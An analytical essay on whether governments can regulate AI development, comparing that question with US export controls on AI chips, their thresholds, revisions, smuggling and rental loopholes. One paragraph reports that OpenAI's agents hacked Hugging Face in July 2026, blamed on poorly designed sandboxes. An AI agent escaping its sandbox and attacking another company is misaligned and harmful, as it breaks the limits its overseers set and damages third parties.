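# Can governments regulate AI innovation? A comparison with export controls on chips

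## The argument that use can be regulated and innovation cannot

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) at several points between the laboratory and the user. Some rules cover physical goods, such as the restrictions the United States has imposed since late 2022 on which advanced AI chips companies may sell to China. Others cover conduct, such as fraud or discrimination in hiring, whether or not the offender used AI. It is less clear whether governments can regulate AI innovation, meaning the research and engineering that lead to new systems. A common argument in policy debates is that officials can control a chip or a finished model, because it exists and somebody owns it, but cannot write sensible rules for a discovery nobody has made yet. Many who make this argument add that a country with strict rules will lose the work to countries with looser ones.

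### How a model gets made

Developers train an AI model by running a general learning algorithm over a very large body of text, images or other data. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, which means giving it a question or a task and getting a result. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, and a model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

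Training and running a model both take compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, or FLOP. If a law applies only to training runs above a certain size, that size is its compute threshold.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains why compute is unusually easy to regulate. A chip has limited capacity, so when one laboratory is using it fully, another cannot use it. Officials can count chips and measure what they do. Frontier training needs thousands of chips in data centers that draw a great deal of power, and satellites can photograph some of these buildings. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all the extreme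 ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm almost for free, and the original holder can keep using it.

An export control is a law that requires a license, or government permission, before a listed item, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls for civilian technology with military uses. They can cover software as well as hardware. The trade economist Bown (2020) describes how the Trump administration began in January 2020 to require a license for foreign sales of certain AI software for satellite imagery. Officials could block a sale by refusing the license.

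A new capability usually passes through four stages. Researchers find a better method, a company develops a model with it, the company releases the model to customers or the public, and people use it. Curl and Rozenshtein divide this process further, by who acts: chipmakers, cloud companies that rent out computing, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that build products on a model, supporting platforms, and end users. The dispute is over how early in the process a law can be effective.

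### The case for regulating use

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in the *Fortune* opinion piece *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024) that export restrictions on chips had brought "limited but likely positive outcomes" for the United States. Attempts to "regulate math", or to put back doors into phones and encryption, had failed every time, according to Casado. He gave no figures for either claim, but predicted that such rules would fail again unless AI brought a material change in "marginal risk", meaning a new class of danger that existing computer systems do not pose. In late 2024, he thought the evidence for such a change was still mostly hypothetical.

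Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at the same firm, argued from legal history in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). The law punishes a person who hurts somebody with a hammer, he observed, but has no separate regime for how to make hammers. American lawmakers likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and held websites and their users responsible for what they did. Fraud and civil rights violations are already illegal when the offender uses AI, so in his view prosecutors need money and technical training more than new statutes. Rules on how to build models would not change a fraudster's liability, but startups would have to pay for compliance work that a large company's lawyers could absorb. A policy newsletter from a16z compares regulating development to "a bank shot" in billiards, whereas regulating harm "aims straight at the target".

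Casado and Perault speak for a16z, which invests in AI companies. The startups it funds would bear some of the costs they warn about, so their facts should be checked, but this isn't a good reason to dismiss their reasoning. Most other prominent advocates of the argument also build or fund AI.

Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes technology from its applications. *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023) explains that a foundation model is technology, and a medical device that uses the model is an application. Ng wants good rules for applications and shares credit for the distinction with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) develops the argument in a letter against SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The letter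 compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. An inspector can judge whether a blender is safe only by examining the blender itself. Ng argues that if motor makers were liable for every bomb, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and blenders would disappear too.

LeCun had taken the same position in a 2021 interview, The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*, where he favored regulating "a particular application rather than a technology". He still opposes slowing development. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jets. The comparison fits poorly with the use-only view, because aviation authorities approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers.

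Casado and Perault's employer, a16z, has since moved partly away from the strict version of this argument. In December 2025, its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still put punishing harmful uses first, but it also suggested that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. It proposed that developers of powerful base models publish some basic facts about those models, and that Congress lead on rules for model development.

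The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a research group with no AI startups to protect, also supports part of the argument. Flynn (2020) reviewed the options for CSET in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020, more than two years before the first broad US controls on AI chips. Flynn judged chipmaking equipment "a highly effective point of export control". Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied 94% of it, and a single firm built the most demanding machines, a few dozen a year at $116 million each. Flynn judged controls on general-purpose AI software and untrained algorithms "unlikely to succeed". Researchers had already published the algorithms, and companies gave the software away because outsiders improved it for free and new employees arrived knowing how to use it.

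The paper only partly fits the popular argument. Flynn thought AI chips were "not yet a promising target" for export controls, because a country that cannot buy chips but can buy the equipment to make them will learn to make its own. According to Flynn, this had already happened once. When US controls kept Intel processors out of a Chinese supercomputer, its builders used a local design, and the machine became the fastest in the world.

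Flynn also classed trained systems as controllable, because they were expensive to produce and their owners had strong reasons to prevent copying. In 2020 such a system did one narrow job. Frontier models now do many, but they are still expensive to produce, and companies that sell access to them still guard the weights. By Flynn's reasoning, closed frontier models would therefore count as controllable, while open-weight models would be in the same category as free software.

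### Three claims

The argument usually arrives as a single thought. It contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Governments can control finished things, such as chips, the machines that make them, and perhaps trained models.
- Governments cannot control advances that nobody has made yet.
- Strict rules in one country move development to other countries.

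Not every advocate wants all of this. Ng, for example, opposed restricting open-source software to keep it from adversaries, arguing that "the price of slowing down AI progress is too high". He was objecting to the slowdown that controls would cause, which leaves open whether they would work.

The best case I know of for the claim about future advances is a problem in drafting the rules, which Casado, Perault and their colleague Jai Ramaswamy discuss in the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*

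A rule about development has to describe the system being developed, and nobody has a stable definition of AI. Any description of today's models will leave loopholes, and engineers will soon build systems it does not cover. A rule against a use, such as fraud, does not need to describe the system. Scholars of technology call a broader form of this problem the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, nobody knows what to regulate, and by the time they know, the technology is hard to change.

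The claim about other countries concerns regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a jurisdiction because its rules are lighter. Advocates often conflate it with other predictions, which need separate evidence. Opponents of SB 1047 told Fortune (2024) that the bill would "let China take the lead", which could happen without any company moving. Another worry, raised in the a16z episode, is that uncertainty about American rules pushes builders toward Chinese open models. Those builders would stay where they are and only switch models.

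### What "regulating innovation" can mean

A government can regulate innovation in at least four ways, and some of them demand much less foresight than others.

A government can ban a line of research. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on a panel in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". How far Hodak is right depends on how much compute frontier training needs. Inspectors can find a data center with thousands of chips without watching everybody's laptop. Algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach the same capability, would make inspection harder and strengthen Hodak's objection.

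A government can license research. Curl and Rozenshtein describe proposals that would require a cloud company to get government approval before hosting a training run above a compute threshold, much as aerospace and nuclear companies need licenses. An official applying such a rule would need to know only the size of the run, not what the model will be able to do.

A government can limit the inputs to research, such as chips, rented computing or data. Chip export controls already do this to laboratories in China, so the usual contrast between controlling chips and regulating innovation is partly false. A laboratory without enough chips trains fewer and smaller models. But Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a chip restriction holds back medical research and climate modeling as much as weapons work.

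A government can also set conditions on releasing a model and leave the research before release alone. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts how officials had already intervened without such a law in June, when they took the AI company Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

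Some proposals fit none of these descriptions well. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes placing duties on large developers as companies, whichever models they build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Parekh calls this the most novel idea in Amodei's recent essay. It is a form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast more capable systems arrive.

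Perault's hammer analogy is an argument against licenses and design rules, and Hodak's point about a surveillance state is an argument against bans. Neither gives much reason to reject limits on inputs, the one kind of control Casado cautiously approves of.

### Risks that come from the model

Jérémie Harris disputed the use-only view in testimony to a Canadian House of Commons committee, published on openparliament.ca. Some risks, Harris said, "irreducibly, come from the model". Harris argued that nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, so a regulator who addresses one use at a time will keep facing new ones. Harris applied this argument only to the more extreme risks and wanted rules on applications for the rest.

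Ng's motor is a weak analogy for these extreme cases. A motor does nothing until somebody builds a machine around it, whereas a general-purpose model already has many abilities, and misusing it may take little further engineering. Ng wrote in his letter that there is no known way to stop users of an open model from training its safeguards away, and that clever prompts can draw harmful answers from closed models too. He concludes that it would be unfair to hold developers liable. Someone more worried about the worst misuse could take the same facts as a reason to act before release, since little can be done afterwards.

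It is harder to say how many risks are of this kind. Curl and Rozenshtein think that few harms are independent of context, because most capabilities have good and bad uses. Detailed knowledge of virology can help a person make a weapon or a vaccine. A rule on the model restricts both uses, and the loss to legitimate users grows with the number of models the rule covers. Bengio (2024), a pioneer of deep learning who supported SB 1047, answered that the bill covered only the largest models and required their developers to run basic safety tests and assess the risks themselves. If that description is right, Perault's worry about startups applies much less to a bill of this type than to rules for every developer.

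Some harms involve no misuse by customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. If he is right, the fault lay in the developer's own engineering, which rules about customers' conduct do not cover. Lausson (2026) reported in *« Le marché et les tribunaux suffiront »* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks the market and the courts are enough. On that view, Hugging Face could sue. But courts usually act after the damage and mostly award money, which is a better remedy for a break-in than for the extreme risks that Harris had in mind.

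## How export controls on AI chips work

Under US law, a company that wants to sell advanced chips to China must check whether they are on a government list. If they are, the company must ask the government for permission to sell them and accept the conditions attached to that permission.

### From the list to the license

BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods, software and technology into numbered entries. Entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. A chip falls under 3A090 if its performance, which an engineer can calculate from its specifications, reaches a set threshold. BIS therefore doesn't have to define artificial intelligence to decide which chips it controls. Casado, Perault and Ramaswamy saw the need for such a definition as the problem in drafting rules on AI development.

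Exporters classify their own products. This was difficult at first because the original rule of October 2022 also covered anything elsewhere on the control list that performed as well as a 3A090 chip. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up legal sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the rule anyway. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the catch-all phrase with nine named entries. It also required exporters to print the classification of these goods on the commercial invoice, so that a foreign buyer who resells them knows what they are.

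The exporter then applies for a license, and officials at BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant it. BIS publishes the presumption, if any, that officials start from. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the exporter gives them a reason to grant it. A case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way.

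Officials consider a chip's destination, user and intended use. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS also considers who owns the buyer, so it treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as a Chinese buyer. Military, nuclear and missile uses face further restrictions. For some less worrying products, such as powerful gaming chips, the seller may only have to notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether it objects.

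Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, which for a large order of AI servers may be far more than the criminal fine. BIS can also cut a company off from US exports. Many of the duties depend on what the seller knows, and the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller who ignores an obvious warning sign can be liable.

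### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The regulation's formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, which is also how chipmakers count, so in practice one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. Makers often advertise a doubled figure that applies only when many of the numbers are zero, but the regulation uses the ordinary one.

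Multiplying by bit length stops a chipmaker from changing the score by choosing a different number format. Nvidia's B200 does about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 36,000 in either format.

Performance density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. Without a limit on density, a maker could split a powerful design into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could wire them together. A density limit still applies to the small chips because splitting the design doesn't change its density.

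Since October 2023, the stricter part of 3A090 has covered data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

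Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after these limits came out. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower tier. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9, so it doesn't meet the other lower-tier test either.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Treatment for a buyer in China |
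|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Below every limit in 3A090, but in April 2025 the government required a license by letter |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | License needed; case-by-case review since January 2026, if the seller meets the conditions |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | License needed; presumption of denial |

The main weakness of total processing performance (TPP) is that it counts only arithmetic. When a model is answering questions, the chip often spends much of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory, so memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's TPP but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth, so it can run a frontier model fairly well even though it is poorly suited to training one.

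### Why chips suit this tool

Curl and Rozenshtein's reasons for regulating compute, limited capacity and a concentrated supply chain, apply directly to export controls on chips. Chips in use are also bulky. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, weighs more than a tonne and draws about 120 kilowatts. Officials can also add up TPP across a shipment, a building or a year, because it is a number.

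The paperwork is manageable too. When BIS loosened its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, it expected about 100 extra license applications a year. An agency can review that many, but it could hardly review every download of a piece of software.

Flynn worried in 2020 that a country unable to buy chips would learn to make them. BIS has tried to address this by also controlling the machines used to make chips. Its October 2022 rule required licenses for certain chipmaking equipment, and a second rule revised those controls in October 2023. The United States depends on other governments for these controls because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that are hardest to replace.

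### How US law reaches chips made abroad

A law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss a chip that goes straight from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to Shanghai.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect circuits, and most chip designers use American design software. A processor that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese company manufactures can therefore need a US license. BIS used the rule heavily against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and wrote a version for advanced computing chips in October 2022.

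BIS also claims authority over foreign-made products that contain controlled American parts. It usually exempts a product if those parts make up only a small share of its value, an exception lawyers call *de minimis*.

American inspectors cannot enter Taiwanese factories at will, so enforcement relies on the companies themselves. Suppliers give each other certificates stating whether an item falls under US jurisdiction, and a manufacturer that ignores the rule risks losing the American tools it needs. The law's reach depends on manufacturers' use of American technology, which could change. BIS would have little legal authority over a factory that used no American equipment or software and whose products contained no American parts.

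A factory may also not know what a customer will do with a chip. In late 2024, processors that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in Huawei's AI hardware. BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. If a designer without approval orders an advanced logic chip, the factory must now presume that it is a controlled data-center chip unless someone shows otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the latest rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption and makes them depend on where the designer or its parent company is based.

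### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Under the rules BIS set in October 2022, a chip needed a license only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400, and later the H800, a version of the more powerful H100 slowed in the same way. Nvidia could legally sell both without a license because their data rates were below the threshold.

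A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, and added the limits on performance density. Because BIS also worried that buyers elsewhere would pass chips on to China, it extended the license requirement to other countries on its watch lists, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent company. Sellers to most of the added countries could expect BIS to approve their licenses.

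Nvidia responded with the H20 chip. In April 2025 the government told the company by letter that the H20 now needed an export license, citing its memory and data-exchange speeds. The government changed its position again that summer.

By then the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued and, in practice, dropped a much more ambitious rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the Biden administration's last week, required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and added a first control on the weights of some closed models. The rule placed few limits on eighteen close allies, kept the policy of denying licenses for arms-embargoed countries, and set quotas for all other countries. Small orders were exempt. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) put the exemption at 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, which is about 1,700 H200s.

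American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. The rule was still formally in force in February 2026, when the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) called this "regulatory purgatory" and warned data-center investors that the current or a later administration could still enforce it.

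In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some chip sales to China easier. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published figures give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above the specifications of an existing product.

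The conditions are strict:

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If they have bought a million H200s, China can have half a million.
- The seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers would otherwise use.
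- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review, so a chip made in Taiwan has to travel there first.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass on model weights trained on them to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

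Because of the condition on model weights, a hardware license can restrict what happens to a model that doesn't exist yet. Oddly, under the rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in China gets case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

Some companies had not understood that the controls covered foreign subsidiaries. The rule the government had stopped enforcing had also changed the older provisions on subsidiaries, and some in the industry were unsure which of those provisions still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance to clarify this. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the November 2023 requirement still applied to subsidiaries outside China.

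A subsidiary could also rent chips instead of buying them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this option to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity over a network. BIS repeated that view in 2014, when cloud computing raised few such concerns. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that by 2026 the TikTok owner had access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway.

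The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 19, 2026. It requires a company to get a license to export or transfer advanced chips if the company knows they will go into a data center that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or another D:5 country. BIS still regulates the chip, with an added condition about who may use it, and did not declare renting out chips to be an export.

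"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 333 B200s or 760 H200s, so ByteDance's Norwegian chips are at least six times the limit. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a large customer's work across several of its own buildings to stay under the limit. A customer who rented 300 B200s from each of several unconnected companies would still seem to fall below the limit.

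The limit applies to computing capacity at any moment, regardless of how long the chips run. If 333 B200s ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is far less than a frontier training run uses today, but enough for a good deal of research.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. Some of ByteDance's computing may qualify. To apply this exemption, BIS has to judge what kind of AI a customer is running, which the TPP limits were designed to avoid.

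Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. The operators can point out that BIS had twice said in writing that such services were outside its rules.

BIS also began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. It repealed the 2025 framework but kept the worldwide reach that the framework had given the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

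### Rules that follow the products

Most of these revisions responded to what companies did after the previous rule. The A800 and H800 led the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to drop the data-exchange test, the H20 led to a letter about memory and data-exchange speeds, and rented chips led to the rule on remote access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the latest rule to the "rapid advancement in cloud computing". The 2025 framework was the most serious attempt to cover routes around the controls before anybody used them, but the government never enforced it.

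Chips keep changing, as research does, so officials who regulate them also have to deal with products that engineers haven't designed yet. Some of those engineers design with the regulation in mind.

But the chip rules have coped with innovation better than this history suggests. Nvidia announced the B200 in March 2024, 17 months after BIS first set the 4,800 limit, and the limit covered it at once. BIS didn't need to foresee the B200 because it had chosen a measure that rises as chips improve. The rules failed when a product was strong in a way they did not measure, or when a customer could use a chip without importing it.

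BIS can also correct its mistakes quickly. Agencies usually have to propose a rule and take comments before issuing it, but the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS issue the rule first and take comments afterwards. When companies asked for more time in 2022, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. This speed also means that companies planning a data center for ten years have had to follow rules that changed about once a year.

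### Checks built into the chip

Once a chip has left the country, BIS depends mostly on documents. Under the January 2026 rule, a laboratory tests chips before they ship, but officials then rely on what the seller and buyer certify about customers and security. Engineers have proposed getting some of the evidence from the chip itself.

The simplest proposal for checking a chip's location is to time its reply to a server. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,500 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometers. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometers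 away. A slow answer is inconclusive because the network may be busy, so an inspector would need several servers and repeated tests.

Much of the technology for verifying a chip's location already exists. Nvidia's data-center chips since the H100 carry a unique key and can sign messages with it. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software that lets customers track the location of their chips, beginning with the Blackwell generation. But the software was optional, and a smuggler would not install it. To catch smugglers, the check would have to be compulsory and hard to remove, and a chip that stopped responding would have to trigger an inspection or lose some of its functions. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required some form of location verification on exported chips.

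Nvidia has argued strongly against a remote off switch, saying that hackers could use it too. A switch could also hurt sales, because foreign customers who suspect that a chip can be tracked or shut down have a reason to buy from another company. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or shutdown functions.

Location checks would do nothing about renting. ByteDance's chips in Norway would pass because they are in Norway. To detect renting, an inspector would need to know who is using a chip or what it is computing. Some researchers have proposed chips that regularly store a short fingerprint of the weights they are training, so that an inspector could later check a developer's account of a training run. Others have proposed limiting how many other chips each chip can connect to, which would allow small jobs and block large ones. These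 designs are much further from use than location checks. They would have to protect the customer's secrets from the inspector and withstand an owner with physical access to the chip and years to try to break it.

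## What the chip controls have achieved and where they fail

Chips should be the easiest part of AI for governments to control. After four years of US controls, Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, yet their best models are only about half a year behind. China's own chip production is growing fast from a very low base. People arguing about whether the controls work often switch between these facts, but a policy can limit a country's access to compute while doing much less to hold back its models.

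### Compute, models and chips

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would together have the same peak speed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies would have the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s by the end of the year and 8.8 million a year later. It estimated that the American lead in training compute was about 16-fold, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

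Nobody knows the Chinese total very precisely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives independent estimates from two analysts, one of 2.7 million from counting chips and one of 2.8 million from estimating how much computing Chinese AI companies need. One of the analysts added that they might both be wrong in ways that cancel out. According to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), China's industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. An exaflop here is 10¹⁸ operations per second. If these are 16-bit operations, which the ministry has usually counted, its total is about 2.2 million H100s. IFP's figure is higher partly because it is for a later date and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

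IFP estimates that the leading Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind the American ones. The lag may be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible figure of nine months. That is still close enough for many customers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. It also found that much of China's apparent progress came from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

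American companies have 16 times the compute but a lead of only half a year, partly because of distillation. Rival laboratories also split that compute and use a lot of it to serve customers, so no single training run gets anything like the national total. And researchers keep finding and publishing methods that need less compute for the same result.

Chinese companies can dominate their home market for AI chips while producing far less computing power than Nvidia. In August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips that year. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, would make only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about its output. Nvidia has largely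 lost the Chinese market, but its sales to the rest of the world could still grow faster than Huawei's sales.

Chip counts also overstate China's computing power, because one Huawei chip does much less work than one of Nvidia's latest. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts the domestic supply for 2026 at 3.5 million AI chips, more than double the year before, including about a million made abroad. Demand was above five million.

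Satellite images give a more direct comparison. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expected the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

### Smuggling

Smugglers usually get restricted chips into China by diversion, in which a company in a third country buys the chips and someone sends them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the size of this trade in two ways.

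Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of all the compute China had. The figure combines two estimates. For the first, the researchers counted the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or to China, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this number for allegations that might be false, then raised it for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of it. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The confidence interval is wide mainly because the detection rate is a guess, and Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

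Customs records also suggest a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that suspicious shipments in 2026 were worth about $11 billion or more. Such gaps in the records can have innocent causes, since China records where a server was made and the exporting country records where it went next. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. But the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and only AI servers cost that much.

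The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Between 2023 and late 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most were from the newer Blackwell generation. Its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

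On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that need a license to receive US technology. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes BIS's reason as a "significant risk" of diversion. Megaspeed maintains that it conducted "lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that BIS is likely to refuse applications to supply the listed companies, and that American and Singaporean investigations continue. The listing can stop new purchases, but it doesn't affect chips that have already been exported.

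Blacklisting a company does less to close other routes. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that some restricted chips reach China through university purchases. Once they arrive, anyone may sell them openly, because Chinese law does not forbid it.

### Renting

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country. China Money Network reports that the internet company Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were seeking similar deals.

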